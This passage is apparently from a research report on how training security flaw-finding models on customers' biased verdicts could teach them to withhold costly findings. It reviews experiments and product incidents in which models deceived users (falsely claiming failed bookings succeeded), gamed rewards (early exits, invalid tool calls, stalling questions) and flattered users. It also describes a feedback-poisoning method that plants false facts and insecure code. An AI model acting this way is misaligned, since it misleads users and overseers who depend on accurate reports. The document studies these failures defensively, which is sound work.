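With the proof requirement, the model earns more reward for reporting a serious flaw than one that is cheap to fix, so it no longer learns to withhold serious flaws. But it also earns reward for vague warnings, four-fifths of which are false, so it could learn to make claims that nobody can test.

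The developer could prevent this by requiring evidence from both sides. The model would have to supply a working demonstration or a precise attack route before a finding counted, so vague warnings would earn no reward. The partner would then have to show why the demonstration failed or did not matter. However, some real flaws are hard to demonstrate, and these would not count either.

### What carries over to training

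Auditors in Gujarat reported truthfully more often once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone else checked their work. A partner that judges findings about its own software has a stronger conflict of interest than those auditors had, because it can give a false verdict itself, while a plant needed an auditor willing to give one.

Fairly small bonuses were enough in Gujarat. The least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate, a third of the top fee, whereas the audit inequality can require enormous penalties to prevent lying. One likely reason the bonuses were enough is that the other reforms had already removed much of what an auditor gained from a false report. A partner gains by avoiding its own repairs and deadlines, so a bonus of similar size would probably have much less effect on it.

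The reform is therefore a better model for independent testers than for partners. A developer could recruit a pool of testing firms, let an outside body assign them to disputed findings at random, pay them a fixed fee that covers the work, and have other firms repeat some of the tests. The developer should not choose the testers for each case, or they might side with it as Gujarat's auditors sided with the plants. The same concern applies to the firms that check Anthropic's findings.

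Like a New York garage, the developer can also lose business by being strict, because customers who dislike a scanner that reports expensive flaws can switch to one that reports fewer. The developer might then make the product more lenient, even if it never trained on customers' verdicts. No study has yet shown this in AI security products, and unlike most drivers, customers who fear a break-in have a reason to want strict findings. But the car inspection studies suggest that developers should not treat customer retention as evidence of accuracy.

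An error in training can spread further and last longer than an error in inspection. A garage that passes a dirty car affects the air around that car, which must be tested again later. A false verdict used in training can also affect other customers, and no recheck is scheduled. One false pass always leaves a dirty car on the road, but one false denial among thousands of verdicts will hardly change a model, so the danger in training comes from many partners making the same false denial.

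This makes it more important to check verdicts before training than after. A developer could leave disputed findings out of training until someone has tested them, and keep the evidence with each verdict so that it can correct the record, if needed, before training the next model.

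## What experiments show about models trained on biased feedback

A model rewarded for work that people approve of can increase its reward by doing better work or by learning what its judges like to hear. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to see which it learns. Most used paid raters or simulated users, and none found so far used judges who owned what was being criticized. The results therefore apply to flaw-finding models only by analogy.

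### Agreeing with the user

The early experiments dealt with sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

One study tested whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of people's choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by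 more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

The team then tested Claude 2's reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, on responses to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

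Two kinds of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of several responses. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that human preferences contribute less to sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the responses people choose, increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one test, a user disputed the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often the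 model abandoned a correct answer.

| Training stage | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 65.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Imitating example answers | 53.4% | 60.5% | 50.9% |
| Preference training | 48.0% | 63.8% | 45.1% |
| Final model | 42.6% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

In two of the three models, preference training made the habit less common.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three datasets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The exceptions depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public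 votes on models' answers, but −2.3 points in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values.

The same team trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

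Most of the raters behind these modest effects had nothing to gain from either answer, so the results can't show how much a model would change if it were trained on verdicts from a partner with a stake in the findings.

Reward models are also still easily influenced by users' suggestions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, models that had favoured the right one switched in 12% to 87% of cases. Suppressing the internal signal associated with agreement lowered the switching rate in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but in one it raised the rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

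### Wrong answers that look right

Training for approval could also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In the version described here, the feedback came from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They also trained a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, rewarding it when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

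After the models were trained, evaluators approved their answers about stories 9.4 percentage points more often and their programs 14.3 points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong story answers, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The story model invented more convincing evidence, and the coding model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators ran.

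Much of this may have come from faults in the experiment. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training program cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could reward little besides convincing arguments.

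When the researchers reran the story task with the full stories, Llama 3.1 and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only this one version of the task and did not repeat the human evaluations. They didn't retrain the coding model, but found that its setup had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

This correction shows when a model is likely to learn to persuade rather than to be accurate. An engineer who reads a flaw report without opening the code is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. A model trained on that engineer's verdicts could earn reward by writing convincing reports, whether or not the flaws are real. If the engineer runs the attack before answering, the model will get no reward for a convincing report of a false flaw.

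### Hiding bad news from simulated users

Carroll also co-led an earlier experiment that found serious manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, which trains on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times, then compared the result with the original model.

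In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Instead, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had not tried to book, or suggested that the user might not want to travel.

A partner that denies real flaws is like these users in that it gives accurate bad news a low rating. But the booking model was hiding its own failure, while a flaw-finder reports someone else's mistake. A partner can also usually inspect its own code, whereas the users couldn't see the error.

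In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a return to drug use. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It did so even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

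The usual safeguards worked poorly. When 2% of users could be manipulated, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

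Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how common such ratings are.

### How many ratings it takes

A user can also give ratings to change the model deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* how one person might plant content in a model that many people use. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either something true or something false, then gives a thumbs-up when the false statement appears. The researchers simulated this by training Zephyr 7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious.

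Before training, the model chose false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag", on 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose them on 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question users would later ask. Its general abilities hardly changed.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. The model chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after it, even when ordinary examples outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1.

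Most of the false facts did not carry over to open-ended questions, but a habit of writing insecure code did. After malicious ratings favoured insecure code, the model disabled a security check on web connections in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something a model can already do is easier than replacing what it knows. They describe the effects under another training method, DPO, as comparable, but report much lower figures of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

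A flaw-finder can already leave a finding out or call it minor, so biased verdicts would only have to reinforce that behaviour. One large partner could plausibly supply a few hundred denials of the same kind of flaw. However, the ordinary ratings in this experiment concerned unrelated subjects, so they did little to counteract the malicious ones. If other partners confirmed the same kind of flaw, their verdicts would counteract the denials.

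### Training for sales, votes and attention

Developers could also train a model on customers' choices, without asking for ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages, and the trained models learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misconduct, such as false claims about a product, and El and Zou compared the rates of misconduct before and after training.

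The checks covered five kinds of misconduct in two models. The rate rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method.

The link between success and dishonesty is less clear in sales. One version of Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of its pitches, up from 0.91%, even though the pitches were barely more popular than before. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in its tables the two figures come from different training methods.

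El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is better evidence than the story experiment that training for approval can make a model more persuasive to people, although more persuasive descriptions are not necessarily false.

### Audiences that want different answers

Identical models can also diverge when they are trained on feedback from different groups. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's came from an audience with those proportions reversed. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ. The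 two copies of Mistral 7B gave different answers to 12% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS 20B and 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The Qwen copies also diverged on subjects left out of the feedback.

In a smaller test with one run per condition, pooling feedback from both groups reduced the difference from 31.9% to 3.8% of answers. But the two groups want opposite things, and pooling would not remove a dislike that partners share.

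A single model can also learn to answer different audiences differently. When each training example named the user's party, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3–4%. The researchers trained each model only once.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that leaves a real flaw unreported to earn a higher reward is reward hacking, so this might affect how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other situations.

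*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether presenting cheating as harmless could stop a model that cheats from becoming worse in other ways. It first trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating on programming tests as compatible with good behaviour. It then gave models 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution could fail while a cheat, such as exiting the program before any test ran, passed. The documents did not prevent the wider misconduct.

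In other cases, models cheat only in the situation where they learned to. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models with a prompt that hinted at a loophole. The models used the loophole almost every time in training, but almost never when the prompt no longer included the hint.

It is unknown whether learning to withhold findings would have wider effects on a model's behavior. A model that exits a test early has plainly avoided the task, but a model that stops reporting flaws its partners reject might learn only that these partners don't want such reports.

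### Six predictions for a flaw-finding model

These experiments and the earlier arithmetic on withheld findings suggest six ways biased verdicts could change a flaw-finder. No experiment found so far has directly shown any of them in a flaw-finder trained on owners' verdicts.

| Predicted behaviour | How to measure it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding costly findings | Share of known flaws reported, by cost of repair | Shown in a similar task |
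| Lowering severity | The model's ratings compared with independent ones | Only inferred |
| Choosing findings that are easy to accept | Share of cheap, familiar flaws in its reports compared with their share of all known flaws | Only inferred |
| Writing more persuasively | How often new readers accept its false findings | Shown in a similar task |
| Giving way when challenged | How often it withdraws true findings after an unsupported denial | Shown in a similar task, but the cause is disputed |
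| Treating partners differently | Its reports on identical code with different descriptions of the owner | Shown in a similar task |

The booking model learned to hide errors because users disliked hearing about them. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, models also learned to avoid whatever a biased verifier rejected. To specifically withhold findings that are hard to fix, a flaw-finder would have to estimate how much work a repair would take. It could probably do so roughly from the code, for example by checking how many other parts of the program depend on the faulty one.

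**Lowering severity.** The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to leave out the harmful consequences of what users wanted to do. In the same way, a flaw-finder could describe an attack accurately but omit what the attacker would gain. Lower ratings are not always a sign of bias, though. Curl's maintainers had good reasons to reject most of the scanner's severity ratings, and a model trained on their verdicts would probably become more accurate.

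**Choosing findings that are easy to accept.** If a partner reads only ten findings a week, a model is rewarded for filling the list with easy, familiar ones. No experiment found so far tests this. The behaviour would also be hard to recognise in a product, because developers have legitimate reasons to favour findings that maintainers can act on quickly.

**Writing more persuasively.** The test with real shoppers supports this prediction. The experiment on stories and programs also supports it, but less strongly because its setup had faults. Better writing is useful when a finding is true, so the effect has to be measured on false findings. If readers accept more false findings after training, then training on the verdicts has raised the false confirmation rate, β, and the next round will reward more false reports.

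AI assistants clearly give way when challenged, but Yang and colleagues found that models often acquire this habit before preference training. Customers with a stake in the findings would reinforce this habit more than ordinary raters if training rewarded a model for withdrawing findings they had denied. A fair test would also include false findings and well-founded objections, since a model that never backs down would be just as unhelpful.

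The therapist experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to treat some users differently, because the model singled out one user in fifty. Some of this effect occurs without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A security scanner may read a partner's threat model before each scan, which could have a similar effect. Removing the partner's name from the training data would not fully prevent a model from treating partners differently, because the code often reveals whose it is.

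### An experiment that would test them

In the closest published work, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used human feedback to train models that point out mistakes in code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also reported some bugs that did not exist. The people giving feedback did not own the code, which other AI models had written, so they had no reason to dispute findings to avoid repairs.

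No experiment found by December 2026 trains a flaw-finder on verdicts from owners who gain by denying flaws. One could work as follows.

Researchers would collect several hundred flaws that testers had already reproduced, along with plausible false findings. The software should be newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't have memorized the published fixes. Repair cost, severity and difficulty of detection should vary independently across the flaws. If the flaws that were most expensive to repair were also the hardest to find, a model might miss them for that reason alone.

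The researchers would then hire professional developers, give each one a project to look after and randomly assign how they are paid. Half would receive a fixed fee. The others would start with a bonus and lose part of it for every hour of repair required by the findings they confirmed. Both groups would judge the same findings. Because of the random assignment, a consistent difference between the groups would have to come from the pay.

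This stage would be useful even without any training, because it would measure how the false denial rate, α, changes with repair cost when the judge has a known incentive. If the bonus didn't affect the verdicts, the researchers could stop there or try a larger one.

Researchers could also separate dishonesty from honest error by showing the developer a working attack and then asking for a second verdict. A developer who still denies the flaw after watching the attack succeed is probably not just mistaken. *RLHS* (2025) uses a related idea for shopping advice, comparing ratings that users give immediately with ratings they give after learning whether the product met their needs.

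For the training stage, the researchers would make copies of one model and train them on four sets of verdicts:

| Source of the verdicts | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The known truth | Shows what the training method can achieve |
| Developers with a fixed fee | Shows the effect of honest mistakes |
| Developers with a bonus to protect | Adds the effect of self-interest |
| The known truth with random errors, at the same overall rates as the bonus group | Shows whether the pattern of errors matters, or only their number |

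The last set is important because the bonus group will probably make more errors in total. If the bonus group's models did no worse than models trained on equally frequent random errors, self-interest would matter only because it adds noise. If the bonus group's models withheld costly flaws and the random-error models did not, the bias itself would be responsible.

Every model must be allowed to report nothing, or it could not learn to withhold findings. The developers should judge new reports from the latest version after each round of training, since a model can learn which reports get favorable verdicts only by producing reports and having them judged. Collecting all these verdicts from people would be slow, so simulated owners could supply most of the later ones if the researchers fitted them to the developers' answers and kept checking them against new answers. Training results vary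 by chance, so each condition needs several runs. Törnberg and colleagues used five for their main comparison.

The final test would use held-out flaws from projects not used in training, and researchers would establish which flaws are real by running attacks rather than relying on opinions. The main result would be the difference between the shares of cheap and costly flaws that each model reports. Suppose models trained on the fixed-fee verdicts find 60% of both kinds, while models trained on the bonus group's verdicts find 60% of cheap flaws but only 45% of costly ones. Ignoring differences between runs, the researchers would need about 340 held-out flaws of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

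When a model fails to report a flaw, it may have withheld it, or training may have made it worse at noticing costly flaws. To distinguish the two, the researchers could separately ask the model to list everything it suspects, with a probability for each item. If a flaw appears on this list but not in the report, the model noticed it and left it out. They should run the test with the prompts and owner descriptions used in training and also with neutral ones, since the Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* and the therapist model both behaved well when the relevant cue was missing.

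The bonus would be far smaller than what a company can lose through a missed deadline or a lawsuit. To partly make up for this, the researchers could randomly assign bonuses of several sizes and see whether false denials, and the habits a model learns from them, increase with the amount at stake.

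## What happened when companies trained models on users' reactions

Several companies have trained products on users' reactions, though no company has published an experiment using verdicts from customers who had reasons to dispute the model's findings. In most cases, the users had asked for the model's help and wanted it to succeed. Some of the models still learned bad habits, and the companies' accounts describe how they found out.

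### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request, partly by rewarding it according to how real users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor does this because coding models usually practise in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

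In each cycle, software records what users do with the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and calculates how to change all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and, if no score has dropped significantly, releases it to users of its Auto setting. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It also means the rewards are based on the behavior of a model almost identical to the one Cursor is updating. With older data, training would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helped.

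Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor does not give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error, so readers can't tell how precise these small changes are.

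Cursor treats users' reactions as rewards that change the weights of its main model. This goes further than Codex Security, where a changed rating only refines the context for later scans. But Cursor's users react to code that Composer wrote for them, and they have no reason to want that code gone.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer issues commands, known as tool calls, to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which a call was invalid and failed, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

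An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five, and scores +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. A broken call gets no score because Cursor throws the example away, so training doesn't discourage broken calls, and they make up a growing share of what the model does. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. In the invented example, a broken call would then score −1, which is lower than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt.

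A model trained to find flaws could benefit from a similar gap. An earlier section suggested leaving disputed findings out of training until someone had tested them. Under that rule, claims too vague to test would never count against the model. A small penalty for findings that remain untested after a fixed period would reduce this advantage.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so some extra questions would have looked like an improvement. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however often Composer did it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor noticed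 the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise how often Composer made edits, but has not published the new formula.

Clarifying questions are the closest known parallel in a deployed product to a flaw-finder that withholds findings, since both responses cost the model nothing.

### Whether users expose cheating

Cursor acknowledges that training on live reactions gives a model more ways to cheat, but argues that cheating is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they need working code, so each attempted cheat is in effect a bug report. Cursor reasons that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

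Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, not complaints. Its staff have also caught bad habits without real users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training sessions in which the model began to write long reasoning into code comments and, on another occasion, to use only the terminal. The team added rewards as needed to correct such behaviour.

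The argument works best when users know what they asked for and can see when it's missing, as when a programmer requests an edit and gets a question instead. But a partner that receives ten findings can't tell that the model left out an eleventh, and may be happier with the shorter list if the eleventh would have taken a month to fix.

The earlier example of a partner that denies half of its serious flaws shows what the developer would see. Suppose the model could report 100 minor flaws and 100 serious ones, and learns to report only the minor ones.

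| | Reports both kinds | Reports only cheap flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 200 | 100 |
| Share the partner confirms | 51% | 57% |
| Share that are real | 75% | 60% |
| Real flaws reported | 150 | 60 |

The confirmation rate rises while the reports become less accurate and miss most of the real flaws. A developer that judged the new version by its users' reactions would conclude that it had improved, and would receive no bug reports showing otherwise.

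A partner that wants to prevent attacks would eventually complain if another scanner or an attacker found a flaw that the model had withheld, but this could take months. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer would release about 430 versions in 90 days, and would then have to work out which one had begun to withhold such flaws.

Monitoring would help more. A developer could track how many costly flaws each version reports, much as Cursor tracks edits. That number might fall only because partners had repaired their software, so it would be better to run every version on the same code with the same known flaws. Cursor already tests each version before release, and a flaw-finder's developer could add this check at the same stage.

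Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A flaw-finder tailored to each partner would give partners the same reason to be honest as using their verdicts only as context, but it would also learn a dishonest partner's dislikes faster.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

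OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked a response. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

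OpenAI's offline tests, run before release without real users, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and released it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

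The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI says that such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to pass. The only warning came from testers who judged the model differently. A developer that trains a flaw-finder on partners' confirmations and then advertises its confirmation rate would have the same difficulty detecting a model that had learned to please those partners.

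Users helped expose the flattery within days, which supports Cursor's argument. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and they could see the flattery in its answers. Customers wouldn't see a withheld finding, so they couldn't complain about it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would take hands-on testing more seriously. Long-term satisfaction would help train a model to find flaws only if something later revealed the flaws it missed, because a partner that nobody attacks may stay satisfied for years.

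OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report any test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. Human approval plausibly played a role, but its effect is hard to separate from the rest of training, as it was in the laboratory experiments on flattery.

### Google's Tricorder

Code-checking tools have used developers' responses for much longer. Google's Tricorder automatically checks code that engineers are about to submit and posts warnings where a colleague reviews the change. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the user chooses not to act on it. This definition includes correct warnings that engineers ignore and excludes mistaken ones that lead to tidier code.

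Google had practical reasons for this definition. Its engineers had abandoned earlier tools that produced too many unwanted warnings. In 2009, hundreds of them reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, they filed bug reports about 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

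Engineers could click "Not useful" on a Tricorder warning, reviewers could click "Please fix", and authors could apply a suggested repair. Google calculated a rate for each set of checks:

Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix).

When a check's "Not useful" rate reached 10%, its developers had to show that they were improving it. Above 25%, Google might switch the check off at once. The formula for the rate leaves out results that engineers didn't act on, even though the definition of an effective false positive depends on inaction. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 results. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them, and 48 received a "Not useful" click. Most of the rest never appeared on screen because they concerned lines that the engineer had not changed.

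One of Google's checks warned engineers who passed too many values to a function that fills in blanks in a text. About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and reported that the check was wrong. It was right every time, because the engineers had used kinds of blank that the function did not support. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the warning to explain this. If Google had trained a model to avoid "Not useful" clicks, the model could have learned to drop a correct warning that only needed a better explanation.

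The clicks worked well for detecting problems. In 2014, a bug in a set of checks for code documentation caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks, and the person who wrote the checks used the click logs and read the complaints to find the cause before changing anything. Programmers also had a reason not to dismiss warnings carelessly, because the colleague reviewing their code could see which ones they had ignored. A developer's outside customers aren't observed in this way.

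### Reviewers that learn from accepted comments

Recent AI code reviewers make more use of what programmers do after a comment. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that checks code against 219 rules. Staff judge a sample of its comments every day, and ByteDance uses these judgments to retrain the models. Separately, it calculates an "Outdated Rate", the share of comments whose flagged lines someone later changes.

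ByteDance considers retiring a rule if its comments are accurate but programmers rarely act on them. This makes sense for a pedantic rule, such as one against writing the number 100 directly into code, but a rule about serious flaws that take a long time to fix could show the same pattern. Programmers changed the code after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors, 17.9% of comments about leaked resources and 11.5% of comments about SQL injection. Some of those comments may have been wrong, and SQL injection was so rare that its figure probably reflects a few dozen cases. A team that relied only on these percentages, which ByteDance calls the Outdated Rate, would keep the spelling rule and drop the SQL injection rule, though ByteDance does not report retiring any of these rules.

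For code written in Go, the rate rose from about 15% to 26.7% over 18 weeks, compared with 35–46% for human reviewers' comments. The last part of the rise began when the team started removing underperforming rules, which raises the average even if the remaining comments are no better than before.

Atlassian, which makes software for programming teams, trained a filter to predict which code review comments will lead to a change in the code. Its reviewer, RovoDev, uses a commercial language model to write comments and a second model to check them against the code before the filter runs. Atlassian trained the filter on more than 50,000 comments to its own engineers, each labelled with whether the code had changed (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*).

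These labels, which Atlassian calls "ground truth", record only what the engineers did. The filter receives the comment without the code, so it cannot check whether the comment is right. It can learn only which subjects and phrases tend to get a response. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all of its eligible projects, the share of comments followed by a change fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining on more data restored the rate. In one week of July 2025, it was 38.7%, compared with 44.45% for comments written by people.

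*What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 RovoDev comments. Engineers changed the code after 43.3% of comments about readability and 41.9% of those about bugs, but after only 28.6% of those about design. The researchers note that design problems often need broader changes. Part of the gap may also come from the method, which counted a comment as resolved only if someone changed the exact line, and a redesign may happen elsewhere. Whatever the cause, a filter trained on such labels would learn to favour comments about readability over those about design.

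*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes another industrial code reviewer, whose makers repeatedly fine-tune its models on developers' feedback. This training is close to the reward route, but the reviewer comments on code quality, such as readability and error handling, rather than on security flaws that a customer disputes.

Kleene, an automated code reviewer at GA technologies in Japan, screens its own draft comments before showing them to developers. It must check each one against three questions, including whether the comment's grounds would persuade the developer. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleene withheld 5,590 of 13,287 draft comments in 65 days. It keeps a record of the withheld comments so that its makers can check whether any were good. Anyone who trains a model to find flaws using customers' verdicts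 would need a similar record.

### Clicks, changed code and later outcomes

These products use three kinds of signal, and each has a different weakness when a flaw is expensive to repair.

| Signal | Main advantage | Main weakness for costly flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, such as a thumbs-down | Arrive quickly and may come with a reason | Few people click, and dislike looks the same as disagreement |
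| Changes to the code | Cover people who never click, and take some effort | Easy repairs come first, and a change may not fix the flaw |
| Later outcomes, such as a repeated test | Can show whether the flaw was there and is gone | Take time, and cover only flaws that somebody reported |

Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. In a later test reported by Atlassian, they rated comments in only 4% to 8.8% of runs. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that a click may mainly show how strongly someone feels. A partner with a repair deadline has strong feelings about findings that are costly to fix, so those findings could attract a disproportionate number of negative clicks. This problem can also affect tests of accuracy. *HalluJudge* (2026) presents a tool that detects comments unsupported by the code, and evaluates it partly using developers' reactions to 557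 RovoDev comments. A thumbs-down on a correct but unwelcome comment could make such a tool look less accurate than it is.

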